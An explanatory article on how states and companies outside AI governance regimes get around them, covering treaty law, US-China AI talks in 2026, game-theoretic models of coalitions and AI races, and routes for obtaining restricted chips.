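# Circumvention of governance regimes that bind only some AI developers

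## What it means for an AI regime to bind only some developers

A governance regime for artificial intelligence is a set of rules on AI development with defined members. These may be states that joined a treaty, companies that joined a consortium, or every developer that works or sells in a certain territory. Some states and companies able to build advanced AI usually remain outside, so the regime's success depends partly on people who never agreed to it. If a country outside the regime trains a system that the rules forbid members to train, the members bear the disadvantages of restraint without preventing the system from being built.

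### Chips, training runs and releases

Current AI models consist of numbers called model weights, often hundreds of billions of them or more. In a training run, a program sets a model's weights by passing enormous quantities of text and other data through the model and adjusting the weights slightly after each portion, until the outputs become useful.

Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI models. Its unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a chip, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses. A modern AI chip can perform roughly 10^15 FLOP a second. Ten thousand such chips running for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 40% of their top speed would perform about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. A rule that applied to training runs above 10^25 FLOP would therefore cover this run.

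Nearly all the expense of a model is in producing its weights, which are then stored as a file. Anyone who has the file can run the model and, with some further training, alter it. Many companies keep the file on their own servers and sell access. Others publish it for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight, and they cannot recall the copies afterwards.

Rules on advanced AI usually attach to chips, training runs or releases, because governments can observe these more easily than ideas and computer code, which cross borders unnoticed. Advanced chips are physical goods from a handful of manufacturers, so customs officers can count them. A large training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months and uses a lot of electricity, so a state can demand advance notice of it or set a computing limit, an amount of training compute above which a rule applies or training is forbidden.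 Releases are public, and a company that wants customers has a reason to obey the authorities where those customers live. But every chip, training run and sale is in a particular place, and the government with power over that place may not belong to the regime.

### Treaties, consortia, export-control blocs and licensing schemes

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), in force since January 1980, sets out the general law of agreements between states. It defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, and a party as a state that has accepted the treaty as binding and for which it has taken effect. It calls any other state a "third State", which means the same as non-party. These definitions do not cover companies, so an AI treaty between states would apply to a laboratory only through the law of a state that had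 joined.

A consortium is a group of states or companies that build advanced AI together or accept common rules for their separate projects. Joining is voluntary, and existing members can refuse applicants, so an outsider may have declined to join or been turned away.

In an export-control bloc, by contrast, members agree to withhold certain goods, such as advanced chips, from other countries. The rules bind exporters inside the bloc. Its targets are outside it and have agreed to nothing, so they can be expected to try to get around the rules from the start.

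A licensing scheme requires developers to get government permission, usually after tests, before they train or release a model. It covers a company because of where the company operates or sells, whether or not the company wants to be covered, and the company can leave by changing one or the other. The American and European rules on AI models raise the same question of which companies they cover, whether or not they strictly require a licence.

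### Bypass, cheating and the rule on third states

Suppose a treaty forbids training runs above a certain size. A party that hides such a run in a military data centre is cheating, because it breaks an obligation it accepted. A non-party that openly carries out the same run has broken no obligation. It is engaged in bypass, which means reaching the result that a regime exists to prevent while outside the regime and not bound by its rules.

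The resulting model may be equally dangerous in both cases, but the remedies differ. If a party cheats, the others can rely on whatever inspections the treaty provides, and the Vienna Convention has an article on ending or suspending a treaty after a breach. Better inspections at home don't help against a non-party, so the parties have only the means that states always have against one another, such as trade, money, persuasion and force.

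Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates neither duties nor rights for a third state, meaning one that is not a party to it, unless that state consents (FCDO, 1980). Under Article 35, a third state takes on an obligation only if the parties intended this and the state expressly accepts the obligation in writing. Rights are easier to grant, because under Article 36 a third state is presumed to assent to a right the parties meant to give it unless something indicates otherwise. An AI treaty could therefore offer its benefits to every state but impose its limits only on states that agree to them.

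The rule also appears in the sister convention for treaties that involve international organisations. A commentary on that convention, *1986 Vienna Convention. Article 34* (2025), treats the rule as a fundamental principle of international law and reports that the lawyers who drafted the article for the UN hardly disputed the principle and argued mostly about its consequences and exceptions.

The main exception is customary law. Article 38 leaves open the possibility that a treaty rule becomes binding on everyone because states generally follow it and regard it as law. This is unlikely to happen for AI in the short run. Custom normally requires broad practice among the states concerned, and only a few states can train the most advanced models. If one of them openly does what the treaty forbids, its conduct counts as evidence against the custom.

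Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed a treaty but still has to ratify it has a lighter duty than a member. It must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it makes clear that it will not become a party. Article 52 makes a treaty void if it was procured by a threat or use of force that violates the UN Charter, so members cannot bind a holdout that way. The article does not mention economic pressure, which many proposed responses to circumvention depend on.

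### Staying out, moving out and working through someone outside

The simplest way for a state to bypass a treaty is to decline to join and let its laboratories continue. A state that joins and later withdraws under the treaty's terms ends up in the same position, with whatever it learned in the meantime. A state could also finish a large training run before joining. Under Article 28 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty does not apply to acts completed before it took effect for that state, unless the parties agree otherwise. A rule that covered only training would therefore not apply to that run, but a rule about possessing or operating the model might, because possession continues after the state joins.

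Companies and people inside the regime can move out of it. A developer can build its next data centre in a country that has not joined, or move its legal seat there, and researchers can take jobs abroad. Under Article 29 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty binds each party for its entire territory unless the parties intend something else. Whether a party must also control what its companies do in other countries depends on the treaty's wording, and a treaty that omits the point may let them avoid its rules by moving their work abroad.

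A developer can also stay where it is and work through someone the rules don't bind. It might rent chips in another country, pay a foreign laboratory to train a model, or download weights that a non-member has published. Chinese companies, for example, now rent chips in overseas data centres, a practice that the US Commerce Department moved to restrict on 16 November 2026, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported.

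The line between bypass and cheating is not always clear. When a trader inside an export-control bloc smuggles chips to a buyer outside, the trader breaks a member's law, but the buyer may have broken none that applies at home. A party that secretly lets its companies finance forbidden runs abroad is cheating if the treaty obliges it to stop such payments; otherwise the payments are bypass. Treaty drafters can therefore turn some bypass into cheating, which gives the members someone to hold responsible, but they cannot do this for a state that stays out and relies on its own resources.

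### What exists in December 2026

No treaty in force limits the training of frontier models, the most capable models of their time. Existing measures include export controls on chips, a US-led bloc for technology supply chains, and American and European rules on models. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have held summits and reached a few spoken or non-binding understandings.

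Military AI has the longest record of such statements. In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed for the first time that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, as Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reported. In February 2026, 85 countries attended a summit in Spain on responsible military AI, and 35 of them signed a declaration of 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and clear chains of command. The signatories included Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine, but not the United States or China.

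The declaration was not binding even on the 35. About 60 countries, including the United States but not China, had endorsed a looser text at the earlier summits in The Hague and Seoul. Asia Financial attributed the reluctance in Spain to strained relations between Washington and its European allies and, citing Yasmin Afina of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, to discomfort with more concrete policies. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible restrictions but do not want to be limited when their adversaries are not.

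The US and China stepped up direct talks on AI in September 2026. At a meeting with Chinese officials in New York on 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. Chip export controls were not up for discussion, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). China's commerce ministry described the AI discussion in that round of trade consultations as the first under the two countries' trade mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

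President Donald Trump and Xi then met in Washington. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quoted the White House fact sheet, which listed a communication channel for incidents and a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", with another session by November. The fact sheet used the term "super intelligence", or SI, which is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. Researchers use superintelligence more narrowly, for AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. The Chinese foreign ministry announced the same channel and dialogue.

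Neither government accepted a limit on what it may build. Two days before the summit, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme to control AI". The Korea Times' *Xi says US, China reach new trade arrangement during summit with Trump* (2026) contrasted that speech with Xi's language about keeping AI under human control. After the summit, Trump said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes" and put the American lead at a year or more, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Sarah Kreps, director of the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, said in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that aggressive joint action is very difficult because each values AI for global competition.

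Before the next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent described a somewhat larger agenda. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Two days before the summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that nobody had yet said publicly who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert.

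The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen. Trump told NBC that it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day Bessent said on CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should be involved in any military decision AI makes and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. Trump also spoke of "joint guardrails" that day, according to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026), and had said he was open to reasonable regulation, but not if it would "destroy trillions of dollars of value".

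There is little evidence of a firm commitment on military AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of the agreement in written statements after the talks. The state news agency Xinhua reported Xi as saying that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, in an account carried by Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry's account likewise contained no specific limits on military systems, according to a Czech report, Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. An unwritten understanding is not a treaty as the Vienna Convention defines the term,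 although Article 3 of the convention leaves open whether such an agreement has legal force. In any case, the understanding concerns the use of AI in war, so a state could honour it fully and still train any AI system it liked.

A second session of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese outlet UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. In early December, Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* reported from a forum in Hong Kong that the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel was still unclear. The heads of the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI had called for wider restraint and said they had slowed their own development. Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, answered at the forum that "development is paramount". Another panellist, Gong Ke, wanted the two governments to agree first on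 what counts as an AI accident and which incidents they must report.

Trump has suggested that no other country is close to the United States and China in AI. If that is right, a binding limit between the two would at first cover almost every frontier developer, and the early danger would come from companies that moved to a third country or worked through someone there. Other states would still be free to catch up, because under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty does not bind states that have not consented to it.

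## Why states and companies stay outside

A government that stays out of a treaty keeps its freedom of action and still gets much of the benefit of the members' restraint. If other countries stop running dangerous experiments, the holdout becomes safer too, without giving anything up. Economists call this free-riding. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, connected it with the consent rule in Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, which lets countries leave others to pay for a shared good.

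Most of the formal work on who joins agreements and who stays out comes from economists who study climate treaties. AI differs from climate in ways that matter for their results, but in both cases each party weighs what it would gain by joining against what it would gain by staying out.

### How large a coalition can hold together

No court or police force can make states keep a treaty, so Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, asked which treaties would survive on their members' self-interest alone. Economists test this with two conditions. A coalition is internally stable if no member would do better by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider would do better by joining. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) traces these conditions to a 1983 study of price cartels. Firms are similarly tempted to stay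 outside a cartel, because they get the high price without having to limit their own sales.

In the standard example, which *Boon or Bane?* (Hagen and Schneider, 2017) also uses, n identical states each choose an amount of effort q, such as cutting emissions or forgoing dangerous AI work. Each state gains b from every unit of effort made anywhere in the world. It loses (c/2)q² from its own effort, so each further unit brings a larger loss than the last.

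A state outside the coalition counts only its own gain. One more unit brings it b and costs it cq, so it stops at q = b/c. The k members of the coalition choose together and count the gain to all of them, so each stops at q = kb/c. Total effort is then

k × kb/c + (n - k) × b/c = (b/c)(k² - k + n).

A member receives b times this total and pays (c/2)(kb/c)², which leaves it with

(b²/c)(k²/2 - k + n).

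Now suppose that one member leaves. It cuts its own effort to b/c, and the k - 1 remaining members cut theirs to (k - 1)b/c, because they no longer count the leaver's gain. The leaver ends up with

(b²/c)(k² - 3k + n + 3/2).

Subtracting the member's payoff from the leaver's gives the gain from leaving:

(b²/2c)(k² - 4k + 3) = (b²/2c)(k - 1)(k - 3).

The coalition is internally stable only if this is zero or less, so k can be at most 3. The formula does not depend on n, the number of states in the world, so the limit is three whether there are ten states or two hundred.

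For ten states, with all payoffs in units of b²/c, the figures are as follows.

| Members | Payoff of a member | Payoff if it leaves | Gain from leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 9.5 | -0.5 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 11.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 14 | 15.5 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 22 | 29.5 | 7.5 |
| 8 | 34 | 51.5 | 17.5 |
| 10 | 50 | 81.5 | 31.5 |

Each of the ten states gets 9.5 without a treaty and would get 50 if all of them cooperated. But the more the others do, the more a single state gains by leaving the work to them. A coalition of three raises total effort from 10 to 16 units of b/c, while full cooperation would raise it to 100. At three members, a state is indifferent between staying and leaving, which is why Nordhaus, in a similar calculation, put the stable size at two or three.

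Other assumptions about costs and benefits allow larger coalitions. Hagen and Schneider note that this happens in Barrett's model when cooperation would bring little benefit. Barrett concluded that self-enforcing treaties can achieve little when many countries share the resource.

### What a penalty on outsiders can do

Suppose that every outsider now suffers a penalty p, for example through lost trade. A member stays if p is at least as large as the gain from leaving, so the coalition holds when

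p ≥ (b²/2c)(k - 1)(k - 3).

Keeping all ten states in the treaty requires a penalty of (9 × 7)/2 = 31.5 b²/c, more than three times what each state would have with no treaty. Keeping six in requires only 7.5 b²/c, so the penalty must rise most to keep the last few states.

Nordhaus tested a penalty of this kind with data on real economies. Members of the proposed "climate club" would each set a domestic price on carbon dioxide emissions at or above an agreed minimum, and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. The model divided the world into 15 regions and covered the 44 combinations of four carbon prices, from $12.50 to $100 a ton, and eleven tariffs, from 0% to 10%. For each combination, a program picked random groups of regions and switched them in or out of the club, keeping the switch if it benefited the group. The search ended when it found no group that would gain by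 switching. This is a harder test than internal and external stability, which consider one country at a time.

With no tariff, no country joined at any carbon price. For example, with a carbon price of $25 and the other rich countries already in the club, the US would gain $7.0 billion a year from climate policy by staying out and lose $1.2 billion by joining, so joining would leave it $8.2 billion worse off. With a 4% tariff, staying out would also cost the US $15.6 billion in trade, while joining would bring it $36.7 billion from its own tariffs on the countries still outside. Joining would then leave the US $44.1 billion a year better off than staying out. Most of the change comes from taxing the remaining outsiders, a benefit that shrinks as they join.

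Even high tariffs failed to get every region to join when the obligations were costly. With a carbon price target of $25 a ton, a tariff of about 2% was enough. With a target of $100, even 10% was not, and under medium tariffs so many regions chose to pay the penalty that the average global carbon price ended up lower than with a $50 target. The cost of complying rises steeply with the target, but the harm from a given tariff does not. An AI treaty that asked states to give up the most valuable technology they expect to have would resemble the high-target case, and a tariff of a few percent would probably not keep them in.

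The results also depend on the assumption that outsiders do not retaliate. Nordhaus proposed changing international trade law to forbid retaliation, but a state outside the club might ignore such a law.

### When outsiders retaliate

Hagen and Schneider let outsiders impose the same tariff on members that members impose on them. In their model, a tariff hurts the country it targets more than it helps the country that imposes it, so every state wants to be on the larger side of a tariff war. In a coalition of k among N equal states, a member exchanges tariffs with N - k outsiders. If it left, it would exchange them with the k - 1 remaining members. The tariffs therefore strengthen the coalition only if k is greater than (N + 1)/2, and they weaken any coalition below that size. With ten equal states, the coalition would need at least six members for tariffs to strengthen it.

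In a simulation of the world economy, the threshold was well above half of world output, and a world with no coalition was also stable. A later summary, *Trade sanctions can harm cooperation on climate protection*, concluded that sanctions could not succeed unless both Europe and the United States were in the coalition.

Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025) reached a more hopeful result in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, which also allowed outsiders to retaliate with trade taxes. In their model, a core group commits first, the other countries respond, and the carbon price is the highest that still brings everyone in. Such a club achieved between 33% and 68% of the best possible cut in emissions. The price could reach $53 a ton with the European Union and the United States as founders, and $89 with China as a third founder. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour disagree with Hagen and Schneider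 about how well sanctions work, but in both models the founding group must be large enough for exclusion from its market to hurt outsiders.

Some states may remain outside even then. Bourany (2024) calculated that the best climate club would impose a 50% tariff on non-members and still leave out Russia, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria and Iran, all fossil fuel producers. Including them would require a lower carbon tax for everyone. A climate treaty can still work without a few such states because they emit a limited share of the total.

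The size condition is hard to meet for AI because the United States and China are the natural founders of a regime and also each other's most important potential holdout. A club that included only one of them would be trying to penalise an economy that could retaliate. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals is a precedent for trade measures, but its members did not have to sanction a rival superpower. A treaty could avoid starting below the threshold by taking effect only once enough states had joined.

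### Leakage

Restraint inside a regime can also increase the restricted activity outside it. The standard example leaves this out because its outsiders choose the same effort, b/c, whatever the members do. Leakage is the increase outside as a share of the reduction inside. If members cut their training compute by 100 units and outsiders add 30 in response, leakage is 30%.

Hagen and Schneider describe the two routes of carbon leakage that climate economists distinguish. Polluting production moves to countries without a carbon price, and the members' lower demand for fossil fuels makes those fuels cheaper for everyone else. AI development could shift outside a regime in similar ways. Customers and investors might turn to laboratories outside the regime, and if members kept selling chips they no longer wanted for training, those chips might become cheaper for outsiders. Export controls could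 block the second route but not the first.

Carbon border taxes are a weak remedy for free-riding on climate policy. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour found that even the best-designed ones would remove only 3.4% of the excess emissions that free-riding causes, partly because they do not apply to goods that countries make and use at home. Similarly, when a government trains an AI system for its own military or research, nothing crosses a border for the regime's members to tax.

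A leakage percentage can also be misleading when the danger depends on what a project builds rather than how much compute the world uses. Ten units of compute that move abroad into harmless applications matter less than one that goes into a forbidden system.

### One project may be enough

Climate damage adds up across countries, so a treaty that covers most emissions prevents most of the harm it aims at. A single AI project, by contrast, might cause a catastrophe for everyone. Let pᵢ be the probability that project i does so. If the projects succeed or fail independently of one another, the chance that none of them causes a catastrophe is the product of all the terms (1 - pᵢ). The chance that at least one does is

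1 - ∏(1 - pᵢ).

Suppose, purely for illustration, that ten projects each carry a 2% risk, for a total risk of 18%. A treaty that stops eight of them cuts the total to 4%. But if the two outsiders respond by racing and their risk rises to 5% each, the total is nearly 10%, and about 40% of the benefit is lost. At 9.6% each, the total returns to 18%, and the members have given up their projects without reducing it.

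Under the formula, a partial treaty can still be useful. When each project carries a small risk, the total risk is close to the sum of the individual risks, much as with emissions, so stopping eight projects out of ten removes almost eight tenths of the danger, provided the other two do not speed up. Partial coverage helps far less when each project is very dangerous. If each carries a 50% risk, stopping eight of ten lowers the total risk only from 99.9% to 75%.

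Very dangerous projects also change the incentive to join. In the standard example, each new member makes free-riding more attractive. But if ten projects each carry a 50% risk, the first to stop lowers the total risk by only a tenth of a percentage point, while the last to stop lowers it from 50% to zero. A state therefore gains little safety by holding back if it expects the others to race, and much more if it expects them all to hold back. Universal racing and universal restraint could both be stable, depending on what governments expect of each other.

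Climate research gives some reason for caution about the hopeful outcome. *Two Margins of Climate Cooperation* (2025) modelled coalitions facing a climate tipping point, a sudden and lasting change for the worse. In the model, the threat increased free-riding and made the coalitions smaller. Nordhaus did not model such thresholds, but remarked that an agreement to stay below one might survive one country leaving and still be unstable when several countries enter and leave.

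### The prize for arriving first

Staying out of a climate treaty mainly saves money, but staying out of an AI treaty might also bring a lasting commercial or military lead, if being the first to develop a very capable system gives one. In that case, the members' restraint makes staying out more attractive, because outsiders face fewer competitors.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, used a model of three competing laboratories to separate this contest from ordinary free-riding. In the model, a catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the future profits of all three. Each laboratory chooses how much of its compute to spend on making its models more capable, and arriving earlier improves its chance of winning a commercial prize. Gan then asked how much risk a month of delay must remove before a laboratory will accept the delay.

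Under a common rule, the laboratories together accept another month of delay if it lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.25 percentage points, which compensates them for receiving their profits later. A laboratory acting alone requires a reduction of 8.3 points. It counts only a third of the danger it creates, which accounts for 0.5 points of the difference. The other 7.5 points arise because a month's delay gives its rivals an advantage in competing for the prize.

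| | Time to the most advanced systems | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories racing | 18 months | 75% |
| No prize for arriving early | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule | 69 months | 6% |

These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a published scenario, and fitted the pull of the prize so that racing laboratories would spend half their compute on research. The share of the difference in risk attributed to the prize also depends on the method. It is about 91% if one removes the prize first, but 39% if one first makes each laboratory count the full danger of its own work.

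A laboratory that slows down alone achieves much less than a common rule would, because its rivals slow down only partly. A voluntary promise would not hold either, since each laboratory would gain by speeding up again. Gan applied the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but contains no penalties and no limit on speed, so in the model it does not slow the race.

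A large enough prize can make states or companies race even when they expect racing to leave them worse off. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) calls the conditions for this the "suicide region". *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) restates the formulas, which compare the leader, who deploys a system first, with the follower. Both suffer the same expected damage if the system fails, so the damage, however large, cancels out when a player chooses between being first and second.

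In an invented example, deployment costs the leader 1 unit, the system has an 80% chance of being safe, and a failure does 2 units of damage to each side. If the system is safe, the follower gets a tenth of a prize worth 1.9 and the leader gets the rest. The leader can expect to lose about 0.03 and the follower about 0.25. Both would be better off if nobody deployed, but each would rather be first than second. Raising the damage makes both outcomes worse without changing that preference. But if the follower received 40% of the prize, each would rather be second, and the rush to deploy would stop.

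This reasoning depends heavily on the assumption that the danger stays the same when one side holds back, because the other will deploy anyway. If several separate projects each add their own risk, a state that stops reduces the total, so it has reason to weigh the damage again when deciding.

### Disbelief and the fear of being overtaken

Governments act on the risk they perceive. A government that considered a catastrophe ten times as bad as winning the race would be good would still race if it thought its own project had less than a 10% chance of causing one. Expert estimates vary so widely that reasonable officials could put the risk above or below that threshold. The states that decline to join are likely to be those with the lowest estimates, and they may take fewer precautions for the same reason.

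*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models both the perceived danger and the fear of falling behind. Two states each choose to pause or to race towards superintelligence at a 15% risk of catastrophe. The result depends on how bad they think a loss of control would be, how much the winner gains over the loser, how far ahead one of them is, and how uncertain they are about who can succeed.

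If two states both think the danger is small compared with the winner's advantage, both race, and this is most likely when they are nearly level. If they think the danger is greater, each would pause if it could be sure the other would too, so the outcome depends on trust. When one state is well ahead, it may prefer to pause, while the one behind sees a chance to overtake and continues. This last case is the closest to bypass, because the leader's caution creates the outsider's opportunity.

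The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, has made the political version of this argument, warning that a pause by the United States alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China" (quoted by Roussel and colleagues). It pointed to the Chinese technology company Alibaba, whose chief executive announced a plan for superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment shortly after prominent scientists had called for a ban.

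A new company has a further reason to stay outside if it expects a regime to preserve the current ranking of firms, because it then loses more by joining than the leaders do. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that critics of the recent calls for a slowdown say government rules could mainly protect the firms already in the lead.

### When restraint serves a state's own interest

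Roussel and colleagues reject the view that racing is always rational. Once a state believes that losing control of AI would be harmful enough, it prefers to pause even if its rival continues, because racing adds to a danger that would destroy them both. If both states believe this, they will keep to a moratorium without the threat of penalties. Roussel and colleagues argue that perceptions are moving in this direction, citing open letters by scientists and polls in which most Americans favour delay. However, public opinion is only indirect evidence of what governments believe, and the statements from Washington and Beijing in the autumn of 2026 still put development first.

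*Against racing to AGI* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by questioning the value of winning. If the race is dangerous even for its winner, a state gains less by racing against a restrained rival (which the paper values at 3) than from mutual restraint (5). These values are judgments, and a government that expects a safe and decisive victory would reverse them.

Fudenberg and Koh studied how such restraint could last without a treaty. In their model, two firms continuously choose their speed while safety research advances at a steady rate, and the risk of disaster depends on how far the more capable firm is ahead of safety. When the danger is low, racing is the only stable outcome of the simple strategies they examine. At intermediate levels, both racing and restraint are stable, and when the danger is high, only restraint is. Under restraint, the leading firm stops at a chosen distance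 ahead of safety and waits, because it would lose its own profits in a disaster.

The model has only two players, and each can see what the other has built. In a variant where firms could hide new capabilities for a time, restraint was harder to sustain because a firm could build a larger lead before its rival reacted. A third state working in secret would pose the same problem, and it might also have less to lose from a disaster than the two leaders.

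An agreement can discourage racing by reducing what a racer stands to gain. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that an AI agreement is most stable when being the first to defect adds as little as possible to a party's chance of winning the race. By the same logic, a state that never joined has less reason to stay out if it could not obtain enough chips to compete.

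## Getting chips, or renting them, from outside the regime

A state or company outside a regime needs chips to do what the regime forbids its members to do. It can buy them with the permission of the governments that control the supply, get them through a third country without permission, make its own, or rent chips that stay in someone else's data centre. Chinese companies have used all four routes since the United States began restricting chip sales to China in October 2022, so most of the evidence concerns them.

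### Who makes the chips

Only a few companies can carry out each step in making an advanced AI chip. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips that developers train models on, and TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures nearly all of them. TSMC needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines to print the finest circuits, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes these machines. Each chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep the chip from sitting idle. SK Hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, and Micron, an American company, make almost all of this memory.

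This concentration gives a small group of governments unusual power. In the climate models, a coalition of three achieves little because everyone else carries on as before. But if the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan (which makes other essential equipment) agreed to withhold advanced chips, outsiders could not carry on without rebuilding an industry that took its leaders decades to develop.

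Under the foreign direct product rule, US export law also covers a chip made abroad if its maker used certain American technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, can therefore require a licence for a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan and a dealer sells to Malaysia.

BIS restricts sales to China as a whole, not only to its armed forces. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explained that a ban on military buyers alone would not work because China's policy of "military-civil fusion" means the best commercial AI is always available to the military. Later rules targeted earlier stages of the supply chain. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) tightened the controls on chipmaking equipment, and the US government restricted high-bandwidth memory at about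 the same time. According to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, the package offered exemptions to countries such as Japan and the Netherlands that adopted matching controls.

### Buying with permission

The H200 is a powerful Nvidia chip, though not its newest. The United States barred its export to China until December 2025, when President Trump said that Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers. A month later, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed BIS's policy from presuming it would refuse licences for these sales to reviewing applications case by case.

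The written conditions were strict. Under the Federal Register text (2026), shipments of a chip to China and Macau could not exceed half the quantity shipped to customers in the United States, and buyers had to stop unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. Laboratories in the United States had to test the chips first, and the government collected a 25% tariff as the chips passed through the country, Financial Express reported in *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

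Washington approved ten Chinese buyers for Nvidia's H200 chips, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Beijing then imposed the tighter limit because it did not want its companies to depend on American technology. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that when the first deliveries arrived in August 2026, the US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China. CNA reported in *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* that by November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

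Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips and related products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. It then stopped shipping them and gave no reason, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The halt showed that Beijing had reason to worry about dependence. A regime that sells restricted chips to outsiders gives them some of the capability it wants to deny them. But it can cut off the supply later, and a cautious outsider will plan for that.

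Developers can buy weaker chips directly, without such arrangements. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million of a less powerful Nvidia graphics card that complies with the export rules, with a total list price of more than $35 billion. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* found that the original controls didn't adequately account for developers making up for weaker chips by using many more of them, though this is much less efficient. Manufacturers could also appear to meet the early limits by understating how fast their chips exchange data.

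### Diversion through third countries

Diversion is buying chips for a permitted destination and then sending them to a forbidden one. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that smuggled chips would supply about 7% of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027, according to The Business Times' *Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*. Such figures are rough because nobody can count smuggled goods directly.

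In October 2026, a dealer in mainland China was asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier. Servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which the United States still bars from China, cost more than 20 million yuan. CNA attributed the increases to limited authorised supply. These prices show that the restrictions hurt buyers, but they also make smuggling more profitable. Beijing's own limits on H200 imports probably account for part of the rise.

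Prosecutors have brought several cases. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had misled suppliers about the final destination of servers that probably contained Nvidia chips. In December 2025, the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to illegally export at least $160 million of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. Trump agreed to licensed H200 sales the same month. American officials also reportedly wanted to put Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer, on a list of restricted companies (The Vanguard USA, 2026).

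These cases probably cover only part of the trade. Jimmy Goodrich, an adviser to the research organisation RAND, said in *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a January 2025 ChinaTalk podcast, that BIS had little capacity for enforcement and did not know where all the chips and data centres were. A customs service could also stop most smuggled chips and still let through enough for one large project, since a developer with 10,000 H200s could carry out a training run of 10^25 FLOP in about a month.

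### Chips made in China

Making chips domestically is the only one of the four routes that a foreign government cannot cut off directly. In September 2023, the Chinese company Huawei released a phone with a processor that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, had made using a 7-nanometre process. Smaller numbers indicate more advanced processes, and the American controls had aimed to hold China at 14 to 16 nanometres. SMIC printed the fine patterns in several passes of an older machine, without extreme ultraviolet machines, a method that is slower and spoils more chips.

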